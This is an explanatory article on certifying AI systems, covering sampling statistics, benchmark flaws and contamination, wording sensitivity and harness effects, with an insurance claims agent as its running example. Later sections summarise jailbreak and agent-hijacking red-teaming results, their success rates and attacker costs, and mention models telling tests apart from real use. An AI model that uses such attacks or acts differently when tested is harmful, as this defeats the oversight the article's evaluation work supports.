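TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, already certifies AI systems in roughly this way. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) sets out the principle behind the audit catalogue that the company developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg. Under this principle, a system is functionally trustworthy when the developer has defined the application domain precisely, set minimum performance requirements according to the risks, and shown on independent random samples that the final model meets them. According to the paper, TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate was the only one on the market in 2023 that covered the quality of the finished AI product as well as the development process.

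The domain definition includes the intended use, the technical requirements for inputs, and the procedure for drawing test samples. A performance figure has no clear meaning without the sampling procedure. If 80% of a factory's parts are blue and 20% are red, an inspection system that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong scores 80% on a simple random sample but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

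The claims agent's overall error rate could hide a weak spot in the same way. If 1% of claims come from tenants and the agent gets 1 in 100 of those wrong, it can meet the overall limit of 1 in 10,000 even though its error rate for tenants is a hundred times that limit. To certify the limit for tenants alone, an assessor would need 30,000 claims from tenants, which would take two and a half years to arrive at 1,000 a month.

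The auditors then run a significance test. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the system gets 94% of its test cases right. With 100 cases the result is inconclusive, because a system with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least that well about 12% of the time. With 200 cases that probability drops to about 3%, and the system passes. The test is valid only if the developers have never seen the test cases, and a public benchmark can hardly meet that condition.

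The catalogue turns the assumptions behind the zero-failure bound into audit requirements. This is a sound basis for moderate targets such as 90% or 99%, but it does not reduce the amount of testing needed to rule out rare failures. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that TÜV AUSTRIA has published only a summary of the catalogue, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine and prevents other auditors from using it to certify a system themselves.

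## What does a benchmark score tell a certifier?

Vendors usually offer an assessor a score on a public benchmark instead of a fresh random sample of real cases, which would cost much more. Suppose the vendor of the claims agent reports that its language model correctly settled 95% of the 1,000 claims in such a benchmark. An assessor who relies on that score makes four assumptions, each of which can fail separately: that the 1,000 claims represent the task, that the benchmark measures the property it is named after, that the deployed system performs like the model tested, and that correct answers lead to good results for policyholders.

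### Sampling error and the best of twenty

The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the items its makers could have included. If they drew the sample at random, a score $s$ on $n$ items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score of 95% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.35 points, either way, so the score on all possible items plausibly lies between 93.6% and 96.4%.

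A rival agent that scores 96% on the same claims may be no better than the first. Suppose the two agents differ on 30 claims, and the rival is right on 20 and the first agent on the other 10. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

Vendors also choose which score to publish. If developers train 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 95%, their scores will still differ by chance. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, or about 1.3 points here. The vendor reports 96.3%, but the chosen version scores about 95% on fresh claims. With 100 versions, the inflation is about 1.7 points. It is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same claims. Developers have good reason to pick the best version, but a certifier needs its score on items that weren't used to choose it.

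Few benchmark papers report any of this uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. For the review, 29 experts coded the articles' definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. 17.1% drew any of their items at random, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article.

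How the questions were chosen matters because the formula covers only random error. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score, even on many of these questions, does not predict how a model handles awkward numbers.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Some benchmark items are wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard measure of AI programming ability, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

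OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the problem description.

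That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A model that scores well above 84% has probably guessed what the tests require or memorized it.

OpenAI found evidence of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

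Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, and OpenAI did not estimate the net effect on any published result. A score of 80.9% on 500 problems has a sampling margin of about 3.4 points, which does not account for either error. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". A public benchmark of old insurance claims would be open to the same contamination if the settlements were also public.

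Benchmarks also become less useful when models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, five recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The puzzles no longer distinguish these models from one another, although they still distinguish them from a recent NVIDIA model that scores 22.7%.

### Construct validity

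Even if a benchmark's items are sound and secret, its score still has to measure the right property. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the property the benchmark is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly. Of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most defined the property they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

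Psychologists check a new test by comparing its scores with those from other tests. The scores should agree with those from tests of the same trait and agree less with those from tests of different traits. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this check to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, sorted the benchmarks into eleven concepts such as reasoning, bias and refusal of harmful requests, and dropped eight benchmarks with saturated or unreliable results. They then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

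Pairs of benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders, as happened with bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content. Among the capability benchmarks, however, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so the two labels may describe one general ability.

BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, but its scores may be hard for a fairness certifier to interpret because they can also reflect reasoning ability. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly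 with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A vendor could therefore improve its BBQ score by training a model to reason better, even if the model became no less biased.

Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another model, than if they shared a concept. In a joint regression, the weight on format was 0.275 and the weight on concept was 0.138. When the researchers divided formats only into those graded by a model and all others, shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

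Weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that any one of them is bad because, as Desai and colleagues point out, a concept like bias may have several real components, which different benchmarks capture. But a certificate that reports "passed a bias benchmark" is almost meaningless, because the result depends on which benchmark the vendor picked. The problem is clearer with refusal, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A certifier who sees only the score for harmful requests will favour a system that is also more likely to refuse harmless ones.

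Resilience is not among the eleven concepts. The study covered only tasks with a single question and answer, which involve no disruption to recover from.

### The 5 to 20% figure

A score also depends on how the tester words the question. To support their case for a statistical certificate, Levy and Perl report that slightly rewording a harmful request makes leading models switch between refusal and compliance 5 to 20% of the time. They write that this "definitively proves" that certification by benchmark can pass unsafe systems.

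The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl co-wrote. The team took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark built from regulations and company policies, and wrote each in 20 ways that kept its meaning, for example by changing capital letters or punctuation. They gave every version to 11 models, and another model judged whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal. For most models, the highest and lowest safety scores across the 20 versions were at least 5% apart, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, they were 20% apart.

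The original result is narrower than Levy and Perl's version of it in two ways. The 11 models tested were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial system. The figure is also the gap between a model's best and worst overall scores, not the rate at which individual responses change. If a model complies with ten requests under one wording and ten different requests under another, 20 responses have changed but the gap is zero.

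Chance also contributes to the gap. If a model refused each request at random 80% of the time, its best and worst scores over 20 rounds of 160 requests would be about 12 points apart even if wording had no effect. Real models are more consistent, so chance contributes less, but the published ranges do not separate its effect from that of wording. The team's significance tests are better evidence. A median of 11 out of 45 pairs differed significantly, compared with about two expected by chance. The wording effect is therefore real for these models, but its size is uncertain and "5 to 20%" is not a general rate.

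### Does wording matter for stronger models?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and open models from the Llama and Qwen families on eight well-known benchmarks with harmless changes to the questions. The changes were typing errors, extra spaces, added remarks and paraphrases. In the sample checked, 99.8% of the changed questions kept all the information needed for an answer. A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

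On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change, such as typing errors or split words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. These figures probably overstate the drop a careful user would see, because they are the worst cases within each group of changes and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Both models are about a year old.

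Romanou and colleagues separate questions that are hard from questions on which the answer depends on the wording. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance over all questions and wordings splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

The first part comes from differences between questions, and the second from differences in how a model does on the same question when only the wording changes. Suppose one claims agent always settles three types of claim correctly and always gets a fourth type wrong. Another always settles half the types correctly, but gets the other half right under only half of the wordings. Both score 75%. For the first agent, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is zero, and the certifier can exclude the fourth type from the operating conditions. For the second, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is two-thirds of the variance, and the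 certifier would have to exclude half of all claims to remove the errors. In the experiments, wording accounted for up to half of a model's variance. The team ran each test only once, so that share also includes any randomness in the model's answers.

Some of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format. A conventional scoring program often marked right answers wrong because they were in an unexpected format. When a language model judged the meaning instead, the differences between templates mostly disappeared. On one science benchmark, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across templates dropped from 28 points to half a point. The average agreement between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

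This result does not account for the other two. Stanovsky's team already used a model as judge. Romanou's team found that typing errors, which Hua's templates did not include, caused the largest losses in commercial models, while paraphrases mostly had mild effects. A reasonable reading is that capable models now cope well with differently worded instructions but less well with careless typing, which is common among policyholders.

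Hua and colleagues' otherwise reassuring study also contains a warning for certifiers. Human annotators checked a sample of the answers and found that 73% of questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates. For the other 27%, whether the answer was judged correct depended on the template. These changes largely cancel out in the average, so the benchmark score is stable, but that doesn't help a policyholder whose claim fails because of how it was phrased.

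### One model, two setups

A model always takes a benchmark through some software, often called a harness, which controls what the model remembers, which tools it can use and how long it may work. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions in which the player must work out the rules and the goal, shows how much the harness can affect a score. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. For its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published a best score of 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% on the standard setup.

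ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's results depended on both the setup and how much reasoning the testers allowed:

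| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The lowest and highest figures in the table belong to the same model. OpenAI used the highest, 99.9%, in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, saying that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The adapted setup is legitimate, since customers can use the same features. At high effort, it also cost less than half as much to run as the standard setup ($18,817 against $40,705). According to ARC Prize, the standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told The Decoder that differing settings are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

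The relevant setup for a certifier is the one the buyer will use. If the insurer's software discards the model's reasoning after every request, a score from the adapted setup applies to a different product. Even a score from the right setup doesn't cover most of the claims agent, including its payment software and the adjusters on call.

Comparisons between vendors need the same care. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI put its model 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. OpenAI's score covered 122 tasks and Claude's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Those nine are 7% of the test, enough to move Claude's score by a few points. They may also be the most interesting tasks for a certifier of resilience, because switching to a backup is part of what the claims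 agent is supposed to do.

### Correct answers and good results

As Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain, scores measure a system's outputs and not its effects on people. Two insurance claims agents might each make ten errors a month. One overpays ten claimants by €20 each, which costs the insurer €200. The other refuses ten valid claims of €5,000 each, and policyholders lose €50,000 unless they appeal. A benchmark that counts correct settlements gives both the same score.

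Weighting errors by the harm they cause would fix that example, but the harm would still depend on what people do next. It is modest if most refused claimants appeal and an adjuster pays them within a week, but severe if the refusal letter is worded so confidently that few appeal. Stored claims don't contain this information, because the claimants can't react to the system's decisions. Relying on stored tests also means assuming that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish between the two.

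### The case for benchmarks

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks, which they contrast with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of a crash well enough to infer that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h will also withstand one at a lower speed, but nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require human involvement and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses, and warnings for all other uses.

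The argument is right about extrapolation, but it is too broad. A random sample supports a conclusion about the population it came from without any theory of how the system works, provided the system stays the same. The alternative also requires a lot of labor. If an adjuster spent 15 minutes on each of the agent's 100,000 monthly claims, the insurer would need 25,000 hours of work a month, and the agent would save little.

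Benchmarks are also quick to run. A typical *Brittlebench* run took 5 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while the 30,000-claim sample for the claims agent takes 7,500 hours of adjusters' time. Other people can repeat a benchmark test and compare systems on it, which is how outsiders discovered many of the faults described above. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks? (2025)*, a review of criticisms from several disciplines, recommends keeping benchmarks but holding them to the same transparency demands as the models they test.

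Benchmark scores are most dependable for ruling systems out. If the claims agent met its limit of 1 error in 10,000, the chance of two or more errors in 1,000 representative claims would be about 0.5%. Two confirmed errors are therefore enough to reject it, and a score of 95% on those claims means 50 errors. The assessor should first have adjusters check the failures, since the test itself may be faulty, which takes less than two days for 50 claims. Confirming that a system is good enough takes far more cases.

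Several improvements would make a passing score worth more:

- **Hidden items.** OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately. An assessor must also replace them regularly, because a vendor that can keep retesting learns from the results even without seeing the questions.
- **Reported uncertainty.** A score should come with its margin of error, the number of versions the vendor tried, and the full settings.
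- **Varied wording.** Bean and colleagues recommend items that test known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to phrasing. The certifier can then report the worst result as well as the average.
- **The buyer's own cases.** The insurer can draw 1,000 recent claims at random, spelling mistakes included, and run them through the complete agent with the settings it will use. Adjusters need about 250 hours to settle them again.

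The last of these removes most of the gap between the benchmark and the certificate. The items come from the certified operating conditions, the test covers the whole system, and the score measures wrong payments directly instead of a general ability that might predict them.

### Claims that a score can carry

Applied to the claims agent, this gives different answers for different lines of the certificate.

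| Certified claim | What a score can do |
|---|---|
| Release 3.2 scored 95% on a named benchmark version, with stated settings, on a stated date | Establish it alone |
| Release 3.2 breaks the limit of 1 wrong payment in 10,000 | Establish it alone, if the items represent real claims and adjusters confirm the errors |
| Release 3.2 meets that limit | Establish it only with a large enough random sample of the insurer's own claims, run through the whole system |
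| The agent is robust to misspelt or unusual claims | Support it, for the kinds of variation in the test |
| The agent treats groups of claimants fairly | Support it, alongside error rates for each group in real claims |
| The agent recovers from an outage within 15 hours | Nothing, unless the test includes an outage |
| Policyholders receive what the insurer owes them | Support it, alongside records of appeals and corrected payments |

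Even a perfect score does not change the third row. By the zero-failure bound, 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 rule out only error rates above about 3 in 1,000, and that threshold is thirty times the agent's limit.

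## Can a certificate cover deliberate attack?

The claims agent's certificate rests on a random sample of claims from ordinary policyholders, who do not know where the agent's faults are. Its limit of 1 wrong payment in 10,000 describes how often ordinary claims trigger a fault. A fraudster looks for those faults and, after finding one claim that the agent wrongly pays, will probably succeed with similar claims, however rare they are among honest policyholders. RoMA, the sampling method that Levy and Perl want certifiers to use, avoids this problem by leaving attackers out. A certificate that covers attackers has to describe them as well as the system.

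### Average and worst case

The calculation behind the zero-failure bound also applies to an attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, about $3/p$ independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A single success is enough for the attacker, even when the fault is so rare that an assessor would need thousands of clean tests to rule it out.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from a public competition, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 red-teamers, people who have permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses, made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models by getting them to obey instructions planted in material the agents read. The red-teamers succeeded at least once against every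 model.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analysed the data, report attack success rates of 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. At 0.5% per attempt, which would be a score of 99.5% on a benchmark, 600 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, 34 attempts are enough. Real attackers may need fewer, because they learn from their failures.

Sampling attackers instead of inputs does not give a reliable bound, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers and attackers do not act independently. If 400 attackers chosen at random all failed, the zero-failure bound would put the share of attackers able to succeed below 0.75%, but once one attacker shares a successful attack, everyone can use it. CAISI found that some attacks worked across many models and tasks, and that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to beat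 the weaker ones. A vendor therefore cannot assume that an obscure product is safe just because nobody has attacked it yet.

### Guarantees within a fixed distance

For some systems, mathematics can rule out every attack up to a certain size, including ones nobody has thought of. This is called certified robustness. The ACAS Xu proofs are one example, but their method works only for small networks. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a firm mathematical basis in 2019, works for large image classifiers.

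The method adds random noise to a photograph many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If somebody alters the original photograph slightly, the new set of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot swing far. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise and $p$ a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. The answer then stays the same for every alteration smaller than

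$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose an insurer's classifier labels 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, all as "water damage". By the zero-failure bound, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of all possible noisy copies would get that label. That share corresponds to 2.75 standard deviations, so with noise of strength 0.25 the guaranteed distance is 0.69. Using 100,000 copies extends it only to 1.00.

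These distances are small. Each colour value in the photograph runs from 0 to 1, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In their best-known result, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers up to a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the photographs in a standard test. A typical photograph in that test has about 150,000 colour values, so a distance of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them changes each one by about a third of the smallest step a screen can display.

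Attackers of language models have no reason to stay within any such distance, since they can write anything and a malicious text need not resemble an approved one. Small changes can also completely alter a text's meaning. For example, an agent should change its answer when "not" is added to "the policy covers floods". A guaranteed distance in words would therefore include texts that should change the answer and exclude most texts an attacker might send. "The same answer" is also hard to define when the output is a page of prose or a series of actions.

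Certified robustness is still useful for narrow components, such as a classifier that sorts damage photographs. A certificate should state the distance in terms a buyer can picture, because a buyer learns almost nothing from "certified robust" without a distance.

### The resilience gap

Without a proof, an assessor has to attack the system and measure what happens. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, published a draft test of this kind in October 2025. It concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that a user writes to get round a system's safety limits. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, put 1,200 hazardous prompts to 39 open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anybody can download. They then applied every attack in a fixed, undisclosed set to every prompt, and had the same AI judge decide whether each answer broke the rules.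 The headline measure is

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe answers at baseline} - \text{safe answers under attack}$$

with both terms as percentages. On average, the models gave safe answers to 79.9% of the prompts at baseline and 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 points. None of the 39 kept its baseline score. On a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two, and four kept their grade despite a lower score.

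In the terms of the claims agent's certificate, the gap measures lost robustness, because the test does not include any recovery. It also says nothing about how safe a model was to begin with:

| Hazard | Safe at baseline | Safe under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 points |
| All twelve hazards | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 points |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 points |

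Sexual content has the smallest gap between scores before and under attack of the twelve hazards, but the worst scores in both conditions. Hate has the largest gap, yet the models handled it better under attack than they handled sexual content without an attack. A model that complied with every harmful request would have a gap of zero, so a certificate that reports the gap should also report both scores.

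According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a model can be graded "Good" even if up to 23.1% of its answers are unsafe, because the scale compares each model with a reference model. Goel and colleagues state that the grades do not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The score under attack is also an average over all the attacks in the set. Suppose one attack works half the time and another never works. The average success rate is 25%. If the testers add eight more attacks that never work, the average falls to 5%, but an attacker who knows the one that works still succeeds half the time. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak attacks dampen their results. All but one of their attacks cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points, so a certifier would learn more from each model's worst result than from its average.

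The AI judge is another source of error. On a sample of answers to attack prompts, it passed 17.1% of the unsafe answers and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. If it had flagged safe answers that often at baseline, even a perfectly safe model would have scored only about 70%, but the average was 80%. The judge must therefore have been more accurate at baseline than under attack, so some of the measured gap between baseline and attack scores may come from the judge rather than the models. Goel and colleagues say that this accuracy would be unacceptable in version 1.0, which MLCommons planned for early 2026.

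### Resistance as a cost

Another way to report resistance is to estimate what an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, did this for four leading models in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They randomly combined 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks into 1,000 candidates, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested the candidates on requests for help in five domains: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

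| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. Someone choosing candidates at random needs about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, whereas the expert's candidates succeeded 77% of the time, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model.

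The cost model multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker tries and the number of attempts per candidate. It assumes the attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and runs a full test of about 100 only if at least half of those succeed. It also gives near-identical jailbreaks less weight than distinct ones. The results depend heavily on such choices. The model gives $206 for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick screening. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

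Unlike the other two figures, the $14,000 is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues found none for those models, so they applied the zero-failure bound. If none of $n$ candidates works, an attacker would probably have to try at least $n/3$ on average. The bound grows with the number of candidates the testers try, so a search ten times as large that also found nothing would have produced a figure of about $140,000 for the same models. If the true average were $14,000, one attacker in ten would succeed for less than about $1,500.

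Errors by the automated judges may have hidden some successes. Human reviewers found that the judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a candidate that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judges missed a third, which may help explain why neither of the weaker models had a universal jailbreak in that domain. The announcement nonetheless describes Grok 4.5 as vulnerable in "every domain we tested". Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros in the table, because reviewers read 200 responses from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and found no jailbreaks.

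FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to have reasonable, state-of-the-art defences, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds works reliably. Several developers already use such defences. Failing the standard is strong evidence that a model's security is behind that of its competitors, but passing proves much less, and FAR.AI says that a clean result "is not a certificate of safety". The standard also compares a developer's defences with current practice, not with what the harm at stake requires.

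### Results for newer models

All four companies have since released newer models, and later results do not fully match FAR.AI's ranking. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the hijacking competition, launched a public tracker in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted hijacking best. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and an open NVIDIA model 94.3% of the time. F5, which sells security products, ranks xAI's Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Opus 5, in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

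Google and xAI may have improved their safeguards since July, but these trackers also use different attacks, and hijacking an agent is a different threat from extracting weapons advice. None of the results comes from rerunning FAR.AI's test on the new models, so a buyer cannot infer from them that Grok 4.7 would now cost more than $58 to break.

The limit of 15 attacks matters as much as the percentage. If every further batch of 15 had the same 2.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 21% over 150 attacks and about 90% over 1,500. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

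The cost of an attack also has to be compared with what the attacker gains. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6 Sol, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. An attacker would pay more for access to those abilities than to a weaker model's, so a cost of $14,000 that is enough to deter attacks on one model may be too low to deter attacks on its successor.

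### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

AILuminate and the FAR.AI leaderboard both use attacks chosen in advance. This makes results repeatable and lets testers compare models under the same conditions. But a vendor can train a model to resist a known set of attacks without making it much more secure. Real attackers also change their approach when one attempt fails, and an adaptive test lets testers do the same. Timm and colleagues deliberately left adaptive attacks for later versions of their standard.

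In January 2025, US government testers examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI reports that its staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks for this model using one set of tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. A certificate based on the 11% figure would have been accurate about the old attacks but badly misleading to anyone who expected new ones.

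In a more recent case, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. Timm and colleagues later ran their 1,500 candidates against the model and found no universal jailbreak. Both results may be right, because OpenAI says it fixed the problem before release. However, the institute could not properly test the final configuration to confirm the fix. A clean result from a fixed test doesn't confirm it either, since the experts were free to look for attacks outside any prepared list.

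Adaptive testing is difficult for certifiers because the result depends on who the testers are and how well they perform at the time, while accredited laboratories are supposed to get the same result from the same product. One option is to give every product testers with similar qualifications, the same number of hours and the same access, but let them choose their attacks. A fixed set of attacks can serve as a less expensive entry test, since a product that fails it does not need adaptive testing.

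### A claim with a budget and a date

Burglary ratings for safes in the United States cover deliberate attack within stated limits. A TL-30 rating means that testers with specified tools failed to get into the safe within 30 minutes of working time, not that nobody can open it. AI vendors could hardly promise more than that, because jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented", according to a draft international standard that MLCommons quotes.

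The equivalent claim for an AI system is that a named version withstood attackers with a stated budget, time and access until a stated date. For the claims agent, with invented details, it might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Claims agent, release 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Four specialists in attacking AI agents, independent of the vendor |
| Budget and time | €50,000, including 400 hours of the specialists' work, over six weeks |
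| Access | The insurer's web form and decision letters, 2,000 test claims, and a written description of the defences; no access to the model's weights |
| What counts as a success | An attack that obtains a payment the policy does not owe on at least 3 of 10 fresh claims |
| Result | Two successes, which the vendor fixed; none in a full repeat of the test on the final release |
| Date | Testing ended on 30 November 2026 |
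| What voids the claim | Any change to the release, or a confirmed success by anyone within the same budget and access |

The access row deserves a buyer's attention. Real fraudsters may have an accomplice at the insurer, and if the model's weights are public, they can practise on their own computers for as long as they like. A test limited to 2,000 claims would then underestimate the threat they pose.

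The assessor also has to define in advance what counts as a successful attack. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed controls on an Anthropic model over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered too narrow to justify a recall. According to F5, the department lifted the controls after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also caught some legitimate requests. If both sides had agreed on a threshold beforehand, they would have known whether the jailbreak was grounds for withdrawing the model.

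The date matters more for an AI system than for a safe. A burglar has to repeat the work on every safe, whereas anybody can easily copy a text that has worked against an AI system. New attacks also appear over time, so even an unchanged release needs new tests.

An insurer can use the €50,000 figure to decide what other protection it needs. The agent pays at most €5,000 per claim, so an attack that costs €50,000 to develop has to produce more than ten payments before it is profitable. If adjusters check 1% of payments at random and recognise the fraud when they see it, they catch it on average at the hundredth payment, after the insurer has lost about €500,000. If they check 10%, they catch it on average at the tenth, and the attacker roughly breaks even. Checking 10% of all claims would take 2,500 hours a month, but the insurer can save much of that work by concentrating on the largest payments,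 which would provide most of an attacker's profit.

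## What if a system behaves differently when tested?

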